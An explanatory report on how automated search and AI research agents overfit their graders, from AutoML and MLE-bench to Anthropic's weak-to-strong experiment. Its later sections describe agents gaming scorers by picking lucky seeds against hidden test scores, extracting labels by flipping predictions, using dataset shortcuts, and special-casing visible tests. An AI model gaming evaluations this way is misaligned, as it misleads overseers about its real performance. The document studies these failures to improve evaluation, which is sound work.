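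For 2025 the organisers introduced a harder set of puzzles and stopped using the same tasks for both the running leaderboard and the final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 "semi-private" tasks for the leaderboard that entrants see during the competition and another 120 private tasks for the final scores.

The same report describes a problem that this separation cannot solve. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used the puzzles' standard number-to-colour code, although the prompt did not mention the puzzles or the colours. They conclude that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, such a model can have an advantage on its first submission, before receiving any feedback. The organisers could not measure this advantage or tell whether the developers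 had intended it.

### Are agents like Kaggle contestants?

Bertran and colleagues tested directly whether agents overfit a validation set. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The agents saw a numerical validation score after each attempt, for up to several hundred attempts, while the researchers kept a separate holdout set hidden. Validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks, which is reassuring. However, each validation set had at least 5,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about a grader with 100 or 500 items.

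Agents submit faster than people. An agent that trains for half an hour per attempt can make up to 96 submissions in 48 hours, which would take a Kaggle entrant with a limit of five a day almost three weeks. But whole competitions have received tens of thousands of submissions without much overfitting, so the number alone is not alarming on a large test set. There is more reason to worry if many agents share their scores, as Chen and colleagues' agents did through a common leaderboard, because each agent can then adapt to the feedback given to all of them. Automated search over model settings also has a more mixed record than Kaggle. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overfitting of this kind in more than half of the runs in some collections.

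We only partly know how diverse agents' methods are. Bertran and colleagues had a second model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or word fragments, and gave it to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The fresh agent matched the original result, within a 5% margin, in 38 of 41 cases. This suggests that the agents mostly found conventional methods, which leave little room for fitting the quirks of a particular test. It does not show how often different submissions make the same errors, which Mania and colleagues' argument depends on. Agents built on the same model might be more alike than a crowd of Kaggle teams, or a large budget might lead them to try stranger ideas.

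Willingness to probe the scorer could matter more than either. The Kaggle record suggests that few contestants attacked the leaderboard successfully, though Whitehill showed that it was possible. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. But this experiment changed both the instructions and the access, and for several tasks it also used smaller or deliberately mislabelled validation sets, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with an ordinary prompt would try to extract answers from scores alone. The unchanged resubmissions that Chen and colleagues caught do show that some agents will exploit a noisy scorer without being told to.

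Penalties are the least tested difference between people and agents. A Kaggle contestant who overfits the public leaderboard may lose the prize when the private scores appear, and the organisers of the ultrasound competition asked the top five teams for their code. An agent that receives only one score has no comparable reason to avoid overfitting. Fear of a private leaderboard cannot fully explain people's good record, though, because ImageNet researchers had no such leaderboard and their rankings largely held. Bertran and colleagues' agents also avoided overfitting when the validation score was their only feedback. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same small grader and tell only one group that a private test would decide the result.

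## Does automated model search overfit the score it optimises?

Automated model search can overfit the score it optimises, though usually only slightly, and the worst cases involve small datasets. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software tries many kinds of model with many settings and keeps the combination with the best validation score. It is similar to an automated research agent but simpler, as it can't read papers or guess how a grader works. It receives only a number after each attempt, so any overfitting is unintentional.

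Hyperparameters are settings that someone has to choose before training starts, such as how many decision trees a model contains or how quickly it learns. Training is an inner loop that fits one model to the training data, and the search over hyperparameters is an outer loop around it. Validation data protect against overfitting in the inner loop. But the outer loop optimises the validation score, so the search can overfit that score even if it trains every model correctly and no model sees a validation example.

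### Why a noisy score misleads a search

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data, which let them compute a model's true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned the same type of classifier on every one. They scored each setting with four-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into four parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the other three, and averages the results.

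Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The type of classifier did not cause this rise. With 4,096 training points and settings tuned to the true error, a classifier of that type got 12.5% of cases wrong, compared with 12.4% for the best possible classifier.

Cawley and Talbot trace the problem to the variance of the score. Let $G(\theta)$ be the true performance of a model with settings $\theta$, and $g(\theta;D)$ the estimate from a dataset $D$. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

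$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g-G)^2\big]=\big(\mathbb{E}_D[g]-G\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g-\mathbb{E}_D[g])^2\big]$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A bias that is the same for every setting doesn't change which one scores best, just as a scale that reads two kilograms heavy still shows which of two parcels is lighter. Variance can change the ranking, as an erratic scale might. Statisticians often recommend cross-validation for its low bias, but Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much when the score is used to choose a model. They found that the performance lost to high variance was often as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms.

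### Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets

In *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, Fabris and Freitas (2019) looked for the same effect in auto-sklearn, a popular AutoML program. Auto-sklearn uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next, and combines up to 50 of the resulting models. Fabris and Freitas ran it for 30 hours on each of 17 datasets. Its validation set stayed the same throughout each run, and it had no access to the test set.

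The final validation AUC was higher than the test AUC by 0.026 on average. On most datasets the gap was under 0.01, but on three it was large:

| Dataset | Training examples | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 0.840 | 0.765 |
| Dorothea | 805 | 0.966 | 0.878 |
| Secom | 1,097 | 0.877 | 0.702 |

On these three, validation AUC rose during the search while test AUC fell. The test sets had only 300 to 470 examples, so chance may account for part of the gaps. Not every small dataset had a large gap; one with 420 training examples had a gap of only 0.012.

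The long searches also achieved little. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the final test AUC was within 0.01 of its value after the first iteration, though five of those were so easy that there was almost nothing left to gain.

### What overtuning measures

A gap between validation and test scores shows that the validation score is too optimistic, but the search may still have chosen well. For example, if every setting's validation error is three points too low, the ranking is still correct and the search picks the best setting.

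Schneider, Bischl and Feurer therefore define a separate quantity in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the incumbent after $t$ attempts, and $\text{test}(\lambda)$ the true error of a model with setting $\lambda$. Overtuning is

$$\text{ot}_t=\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$$

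Overtuning is how much higher the current incumbent's true error is than that of the best earlier incumbent. Suppose the first incumbent has a true error of 20%, a later one 15%, and the final one 16%. Overtuning is then one percentage point. To compare different problems, relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement over the first incumbent, which is five points here, giving 0.2. A value above 1 means that the final model is worse than the first incumbent.

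They calculated this for seven published collections of search records, covering methods from linear models to neural networks. The searches had tried settings at random or from a fixed grid. The relative measure is unstable when a search barely improves on its starting point, so they left out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which the test result never improved by more than 0.001.

About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. The other 40% ended with a model worse than one they had already found, though in many cases the loss was small. The relative value was below 0.1 in 70% of all these runs. It was above 1 in about 10%, which means the user would have done better not to search. The share among all searches may differ, because the excluded runs include some that never beat their starting point and may have finished below it. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others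 more than 15% of runs lost all their progress.

### Data size, resampling and other remedies

One of the collections came from a controlled experiment, so Schneider, Bischl and Feurer could separate the causes. It had 14,400 random searches of 500 attempts each, with three dataset sizes and four ways of computing the validation score. The simplest was a single split, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation. The one that needed the most computation was five-fold cross-validation repeated five times with different divisions of the data. The percentages below follow from the coefficients of their statistical models.

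| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 24% lower | 12% lower |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 47% lower | 34% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 25% lower | 27% lower |
| Repeated five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | 38% lower | 39% lower |

Repeated cross-validation helped about as much as a tenfold increase in data, but it requires training 25 models for every setting. The type of model mattered more than either. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off before the 500th attempt.

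Random search does not adapt to its scores, so it can overfit only when it selects the best-scoring result. Bayesian optimisation is closer to what an agent does, because it uses earlier scores to predict which settings are worth trying. In a comparison over 250 attempts, two Bayesian methods had slightly higher odds of overtuning than random search, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred, so adapting to the scores was not especially harmful here.

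The evidence is mixed for two remedies that need less computation. One is to reshuffle the data so that each setting gets a new random split. Over the whole experiment, this made overtuning slightly more common. When the search used a single split and AUC as its metric, reshuffling cut both the odds and the size of overtuning by about a quarter, but the gap between validation and test scores grew by about 0.055. In that case the search chose better models but its validation scores became less trustworthy, so reshuffling suits someone who wants a good model and doesn't intend to report the winning score.

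The other option is to stop the search once further gains are likely to be noise. In runs that already used five-fold cross-validation, such a stopping rule reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer consider this a modest benefit, because there was little overtuning left to remove and a search that stops early may miss a better setting.

A third option is to keep some data aside and use them only for the final choice. In a 2018 study, Lévesque tuned one type of model on 118 datasets and found that keeping data aside made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

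Newer work doesn't suggest that the problem is growing. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over up to 200 attempts, with only small gaps between them. When the hyperparameter search stalled, both stopped improving at the same time, which suggests that the search had run out of better settings to find.

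### MLE-bench and the final choice

A language-model agent has far more freedom than AutoML because it writes the whole program and often decides how to validate it. MLE-bench tests such agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent typically gets 24 hours to write code, train models and submit predictions, and it earns a medal if its test score would have ranked high enough on the Kaggle leaderboard. It receives no test scores while it works, so it has to hold back some of the training data to evaluate its own models.

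Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much agents lose by relying on their own validation scores. They tested four agents on 22 of the competitions. Each agent repeatedly revised its earlier programs, then submitted the one with the best validation score. For one agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

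They then let the test score replace the validation score, first only for the final choice and then for the whole search:

- With test scores guiding only the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points.
- With test scores guiding the search as well, it rose by 9.4 and 12.4 points for the two agents with more exploratory searches, and by 15 and 16.6 points for the two that always worked on their current best program.

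The best agent won medals in about 47% of attempts. Most of the shortfall arose when the agents chose a final program, because they had already written better ones but failed to recognise them.

These gains overstate how much the agents had overfitted. Choosing by test score also selects programs that were lucky on the test, so it would produce a gain even if every program were equally good. This also applies to another of the study's results, that the best of an agent's top three programs by validation score did about 10 points better than its single choice. Kaggle lets entrants choose more than one final entry, but someone who must deploy a single model doesn't have that option.

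*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (January 2026) also found that validation scores were an imperfect proxy for test performance, with an accuracy of 72.2%. It attributes the errors to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data.

### Overfitting or inconsistent grading?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 study, revised that study's explanation. The earlier agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a program could rank first because its split happened to be easy or because of a bug. In one case, faulty code reported a perfect score regardless of the data, which ruined the rest of the search because no later program could beat it.

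They replaced this with a fixed procedure. Before each search they divided the labelled data into three parts:

1. The agents trained their models on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program scored every submission on another 10%. The agents saw the scores but not the answers.
3. The last 10% served only to choose the final submission, and nobody used it during the search.

The agents worked on 30 MLE-bench competitions for up to 72 hours. When they graded themselves, they ranked on average above 56.8% of the leaderboard after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With the fixed grading procedure, they ranked above 71.8% and 76.0%, even though they had a fifth less training data.

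The agents' search was guided by the second part of the data, and choosing the final program by its score on that part worked almost as well as choosing by the untouched third part. If the agents had adapted to quirks of the second part, choosing by the third should have produced clearly better results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from memorising the data, though they expect that overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

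The comparison supports the claim about memorisation. But the old agents were still overfitting in a broader sense, because they kept programs that were lucky enough to get an easy split. The new procedure also changed several things at once, including who ran the scoring code, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the gap for newer agents, again without showing them test scores. They compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best test score, by the percentage of human entries each beat. After 24 hours on 29 competitions, the gap was 1.9 percentage points for a single agent working continuously and 6.8 for a series of independent attempts. They suggest, but did not test, that the single agent's scores were comparable with one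 another because it kept to one validation method, while each independent attempt devised its own.

They did try three ways to narrow the gap for independent attempts, in runs of 12 hours:

| Set-up | Chosen by validation score | Best by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions on how to validate | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared starting program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
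| Hidden validation set, fixed in advance | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The shared starting program gave the smallest gap, but largely because the best available submission got worse. The score in the second column, which is the one that matters in practice, hardly changed. The uncertainties are too wide to rank the four set-ups.

A fixed hidden set did little here, though it helped a lot in *AIRA2*, probably because the two experiments used scores differently. In *AIRA2*, scores determined which programs later attempts would build on, so one false success could misdirect many hours of work. Here each attempt started afresh, so a misleading score could spoil only the final choice.

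### Open research loops

In 2026 many people began running plain hill-climbing loops like the one in *BAITBENCH*, often calling them autoresearch after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. These loops can produce real gains. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents built programs to align text with recordings of Quran recitation. The best program did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that engineers had refined for months, and it replaced that pipeline in a working application.

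But automated search can also lower the validation error without lowering the error on new models at all. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had a coding agent look for a way to estimate how well a model would do on 107 computer-use tasks by running only 32 of them. The agent had the full results of six models. To score a candidate method, the researchers fitted it to five of these models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this for each model in turn. They hid a seventh model's results from the agent. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

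Each candidate had gone through proper cross-validation, so this is an extreme case of the failure that Cawley and Talbot described. There are roughly $10^{27}$ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and many will give accurate estimates for six particular models by chance. One extra model is a small test, but the result gives no sign that the search achieved anything.

Agents that control their own evaluation can use cruder methods to raise their score. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) notes that loops built around a single score are known to raise it by changing random seeds or narrowing the validation split. A grader that runs outside the agent's workspace, on data the agent cannot change, prevents it from narrowing the split, but the agent can still retrain the same method with different seeds and keep the highest score.

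### When the search sees the test score

The searches in the AutoML and MLE-bench experiments had no access to test scores, except in the runs where Toledo and colleagues deliberately used them. An overfitted search could therefore choose a poor model, but the test score was still a fair estimate of that model's quality. When an agent queries a hidden grader after every attempt, the grader's score is no longer a fair estimate, and a bad choice goes undetected unless there is another test.

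In those deliberate runs, when test scores guided the whole search, the agents' medal rate was up to 16.6 percentage points higher. Part of the gain was real, because a more reliable signal leads to better programs, and part was luck on the test items. Toledo and colleagues had no third dataset to separate the two. Anyone who sees only the final score from a hidden grader that the agent has queried throughout its search cannot separate them either.

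*SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a loop that separates development from testing more strictly. Its agents used development tasks to improve the software around a coding model, and the researchers ran a separate benchmark only after freezing the result. If a candidate failed, they rejected it without further tuning. Even this rule is safe only while failures are rare, because a team that keeps launching new searches until one passes is again selecting on the test, using one pass-or-fail result per search.

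## What did automated alignment researchers do with a scorer they could only query?

The agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, raised their score from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days, on a scale where 1 means full success. They also found four ways of cheating that the researchers had not foreseen. In most of the experiments on automated search, agents saw no test scores while they worked, but these agents could request one as often as they liked. They could not read the correct answers, so they could learn about the answers only from the scores or from patterns in the data.

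### The weak-to-strong problem

The agents had to find a way to train a capable model when the only teacher is a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this task as a stand-in for supervising future AI systems whose work people may not be able to check, such as a million lines of complicated code. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman system. They hoped the larger model already had most of the necessary knowledge, so that even flawed teaching could bring it out.

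*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy. This is the weak teacher.
2. Let the teacher label other examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it can do with perfect supervision. This is the ceiling.

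Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the fully supervised student 80%, and a student trained with a new method 75%. The new method has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. Dividing by the gap also magnifies small differences. Here, one percentage point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05.

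This research imitates a situation in which nobody would have the correct labels. Burns and colleagues allow them only to measure progress. A method that needs correct labels to produce its answers has not solved the problem, however high its PGR.

### Models, data and scorer

Wen and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The gap between them was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. They used three datasets with binary answers. Each had a test split from the same source as the training data and an out-of-distribution split, which differed from the training data in a known way.

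| Task | Training data and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Is this answer to a maths problem correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests |
| Is this program correct? | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

They tried to remove obvious shortcuts. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that difficulty alone would not predict the answer. They also collected programs from different language models, so that one model's style would not reveal the answer.

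Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, searched for methods on the chat data, which had proved the hardest to game. Each had its own sandbox with code for training models and running the researchers' baseline methods. The agents shared findings on a forum and could download one another's code. Wen and colleagues removed all correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent a list of predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

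Each agent also got a vague starting direction, such as using tools that look inside the model or giving some training examples more weight. Without separate directions, all nine agents soon converged on a few ideas. Even so, they reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment for a wider audience.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

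Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after another five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, as in the example above, the humans' student would have been right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

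Some of the agents' methods were inventive. One with a PGR of 0.93 uses several steps, none of which needs a correct label. It first looks for a signal inside the strong model that separates good replies from bad ones, and gives more weight to training examples on which this signal and the weak teacher agree. It then adjusts the model so that its preference stays the same when the two replies swap places. Finally, it averages the predictions of 16 separately trained copies.

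The comparison with the two authors favors the agents, though. The authors tuned published methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones, had the authors' baseline code to build on, and worked for 800 hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) class the experiment as a task with an automatic scorer and describe the result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison". They gave other agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with no metric to optimize. These agents handled the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

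### Four ways of cheating

Agents found two shortcuts that involved no weak-to-strong learning. In the maths data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually the correct one. It ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick the most common answer every time. In the coding data, agents worked out how to group the programs by the language model that had written them, and then which groups contained more correct programs. The researchers had used several models to avoid a bias towards one model's style, which made this second shortcut possible.

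Agents also deliberately selected lucky results. A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, so the same program with a different seed produces a slightly different model. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Part of the winner's lead may have been real, because some training runs do produce better models than others. But the agent was choosing each new teacher using scores computed from the hidden test labels, which a real weak supervisor would not have. The 16-copy method above handles seeds properly by averaging over them, which reduces the influence of chance.

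Other agents extracted answers from the scores by changing one prediction at a time, the simplest of the label-recovery attacks described earlier. An agent estimated how sure it was of each prediction, picked the five it was least sure of, and tried both answers for each to see which gave the higher PGR. On a test of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.005. If the agent had already guessed about half of the five correctly, learning them all would add only about 0.01, but the gain grows if it goes on to the next five. In Anthropic's later study, Chen and colleagues made this harder by accepting only trained models.

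Finally, on the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs, ran them, and used the results as labels. Engineers normally check programs this way, but here it defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out what a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. The method used neither the strong model nor the weak teacher. It fits best under shortcuts, although the agents got the answers by doing the task another way rather than by spotting a pattern.

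| What the agents did | Route | Does it need test scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Used common answers or the programs' authorship | Shortcut | No, but scores can confirm that it works |
| Kept the best random seed, round after round | Selecting lucky results | Yes |
| Tried both answers on uncertain items | Extracting answers from scores | Yes |
| Ran the programs | Shortcut | No |

The agents knew that the server compared their predictions with fixed labels, so they had little to guess about the grader's rules, and nothing in the list involves guessing them.

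### Patches and submission limits

None of the authors predicted any of these hacks before running the agents. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat that the authors had not expected either. Some of the techniques were already known. Whitehill had recovered hidden labels from Kaggle scores years earlier, and anyone who trains neural networks knows that some seeds score better than others. The new finding is that research agents may use such techniques on their own initiative.

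Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the cheating worse, but limits helped only when they were very strict. The paper's example is about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of hill-climbing. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Ten is an illustration, not a measured threshold, so it may not carry over to other tasks or models.

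A moderate cap on submissions does little to prevent label recovery. On a two-way task with exact scores, an agent can learn five labels with six submissions, one for reference and one for each changed answer. That leaves four submissions for research under a cap of ten but 94 under a cap of 100, where cheating uses only a small share of what the agent is allowed.

It is less obvious why even a very tight cap would suppress shortcuts, because an agent can run a program and read the result without contacting the scorer. Agents may need a few scores to learn that a shortcut works. If so, a cap would do little against an agent that can recognise a good shortcut without being scored.

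### How much of the 0.97 was luck?

Bowkis and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a metric and people have to judge whether what it stands for has improved too. The 0.97 needs that kind of judgement because it is in effect a validation score. Over 800 hours, the agents chose which ideas to pursue by their scores on the test set, and 0.97 is the best of those scores.

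Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that had gamed the task. Disqualifying them doesn't remove the upward bias from taking the best of many honest attempts. In the earlier example of 150 equally good submissions and 1,000 test items, the best score was about 4 points too high, or 0.2 of PGR if the gap is 20 points. That is nearly as large as the humans' result of 0.23, but much smaller than the 0.74 difference between the humans and the agents. With 1,500 submissions, the bias would rise only to about 0.25.

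Ordinary luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Label recovery could in principle explain any score. An agent that recovered every label would have 100% accuracy, which in the example gives a PGR of 2, and a student so far above its own ceiling would arouse suspicion. But an agent that recovered only some of the labels could stop at a believable score, so how far the 0.97 can be trusted depends partly on how well Anthropic checked the winning entry.

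Wen and colleagues also checked whether the agents were overfitting by piling up tricks that worked only on this dataset. They tracked the length of the code and had Claude rate its complexity. Complexity rose with PGR early on, then stayed nearly level while PGR kept rising. This is some evidence that the later gains didn't come from increasingly elaborate methods, but it doesn't show whether the agents selected lucky seeds, which raises the score without adding code.

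Burns and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2023, because they too checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. They kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of that process, so they could then test the methods on a new model and new tasks. Wen and colleagues reserved their maths and coding datasets for a similar check, but used the same two Qwen models as in development.

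### Two methods on mathematics and code

They took two of the agents' methods from the chat data and applied them to both reserved datasets. They were allowed to adjust settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic describes these as the two highest-performing methods and gives the results:

| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the chat data | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on the chat data | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

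The human-tuned methods mostly scored around 0.2 on all three datasets, and the agents' 0.47 on code was still about double the best human result. This transfer to maths and code is the best evidence that the agents had found something real. Selecting methods by their chat scores could not have favoured those that got lucky on maths problems, so a method that scored 0.97 on chat through luck would have had no reason to reach 0.94 on maths.

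The runner-up failed on code because it relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before any training, which were much worse for code than for maths. This can explain the failure without any overfitting to particular test items. The method may have worked as intended on the chat data but depended on initial judgements that were not good enough on the coding task.

Maths and code can still serve as a final check, even though the agents had found so many ways to game them, because agents find shortcuts by searching and a finished method from another dataset involves no new search. The researchers were allowed to adjust settings, which weakens this protection a little. If they chose settings by their PGR on the new datasets, the transfer scores are also slightly too high, but not by nearly enough to account for 0.94.

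### Why the out-of-distribution split missed the shortcuts

Each dataset already had an out-of-distribution split meant to expose methods that had learned quirks of the training data. The high-scoring ideas that Wen and colleagues examined, which exploited patterns in the maths and coding data, also did well on this split. They warn against relying on such tests to detect the patterns agents exploit.

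The design of the splits may explain this. The new maths items came from a different set of problems, and the new code items came from harder problems. Neither change would necessarily disturb the patterns the agents used. When several models answer a contest problem, the right answer may still be the most common one, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A model that writes better programs than another on easy problems may also do so on hard ones. Running a program also shows whether it works, however hard the problem was.

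An out-of-distribution test catches a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut uses, and its designers may not know which feature that is. Wen and colleagues recommend letting agents search on several datasets and domains at once, then testing the resulting ideas on new datasets.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The reserved datasets tested the methods on new tasks but with the same small models. Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. This method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. It works by correcting the weak teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

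1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example.
3. Combine the two sources of information into corrected labels.
4. Train the student on these labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and correct the labels again.

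The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. For comparison, two equally good models tested on 2,000 items would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance if one was right and the other wrong on a tenth of the items. The 0.5 was also the best result among the configurations the researchers tried, so it is weak evidence of any improvement.

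The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect vanished in production, and Anthropic also describes the method tested in production as the agents' most effective. But the technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the production trial gives no direct evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

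Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit what Sonnet 4 knew. They asked it only for a single-letter answer, A or B, and its preferences came out too weak to correct many labels. They did not let the model reason before answering, or compare the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. The explanation is plausible because the method can't work without a usable signal in its first step. But this dependence is also a limitation of the method, which was developed on a model where simple prompts were enough.

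The researchers accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which they were found, so an idea transfers only where the same features are present. A single failed trial can't show whether Sonnet 4 lacked the necessary signal or the prompts failed to elicit it. Repeating the trial with better prompts would help to distinguish these explanations, as would testing the method that scored 0.97 on Sonnet 4.

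## What do coding agents do when some tests are visible and others are hidden?

Many coding agents write code that passes the visible tests without doing the task, especially when a user keeps pressing for a higher score or when no program that does the task properly could pass. How often this happens varies widely between models, and a clear instruction can make it much rarer.

Coding agents can often read part of their grader, unlike the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, which could not read any of the correct answers. This is because programmers normally work with tests, short pieces of code that run a program on some input and check the output. The agent runs the visible tests as it works and uses the failures to fix its program, so these tests act as validation data. The hidden tests act as test data, checking whether the program also works on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

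Some benchmarks hide all the tests they use for grading. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it stood before a human fixed the problem. The agent's code must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as tests that check that nothing else broke.

### Two programs with the same scores

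Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers. The visible tests check that 7 and 13 are prime and that 9 is not. This program passes all three:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    return n in (7, 13)
```

Programmers call this special-casing, because the program recognises the test inputs and returns the answers the tests expect. An honest agent might instead write a program that looks for divisors:

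```python
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

This works for every number from 2 upwards. But if n is 1, there are no divisors to try, so the function returns True, although 1 is not a prime number. With three hidden tests, the results are:

| Input | Correct answer | Special-cased program | Honest program |
|---|---|---|---|
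| 7 (visible) | True | True | True |
| 13 (visible) | True | True | True |
| 9 (visible) | False | False | False |
| 11 (hidden) | True | **False** | True |
| 15 (hidden) | False | False | False |
| 1 (hidden) | False | False | **True** |

Both programs pass all the visible tests and two of the three hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates is the same even though only one agent cheated. More hidden tests would separate the programs, because the special-cased one gets every prime outside its special cases wrong, while the honest agent's program fails only on numbers below 2. With few hidden tests, someone has to read the code to tell which agent cheated.

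*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in their graders. Each problem also had a secure grader, and the researchers measured reward hacking by the difference between the two scores. But many of the apparent hacks in one training run were genuine attempts with bugs that the weaker grader's tests had missed. A small model, Qwen 3 4B, appeared to exploit graders with too few tests largely because its genuine solutions tended to fail on unusual inputs. EleutherAI has since reduced the number of these false alarms.

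### Pressing an agent for a higher score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user supervises an agent mainly by asking for a better score. The agents were supposed to build models that would work on both a public evaluation set, whose answers were in their workspace, and a hidden private set.

In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs to classify census records. They had 600 records for training and 200 for public evaluation, and the researchers kept 200 more for private evaluation. After each round, the models received a user message with the public score and a request for an improvement. All ten runs ended with a public accuracy of 100%, but the average private accuracy stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first exploited the public answers in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

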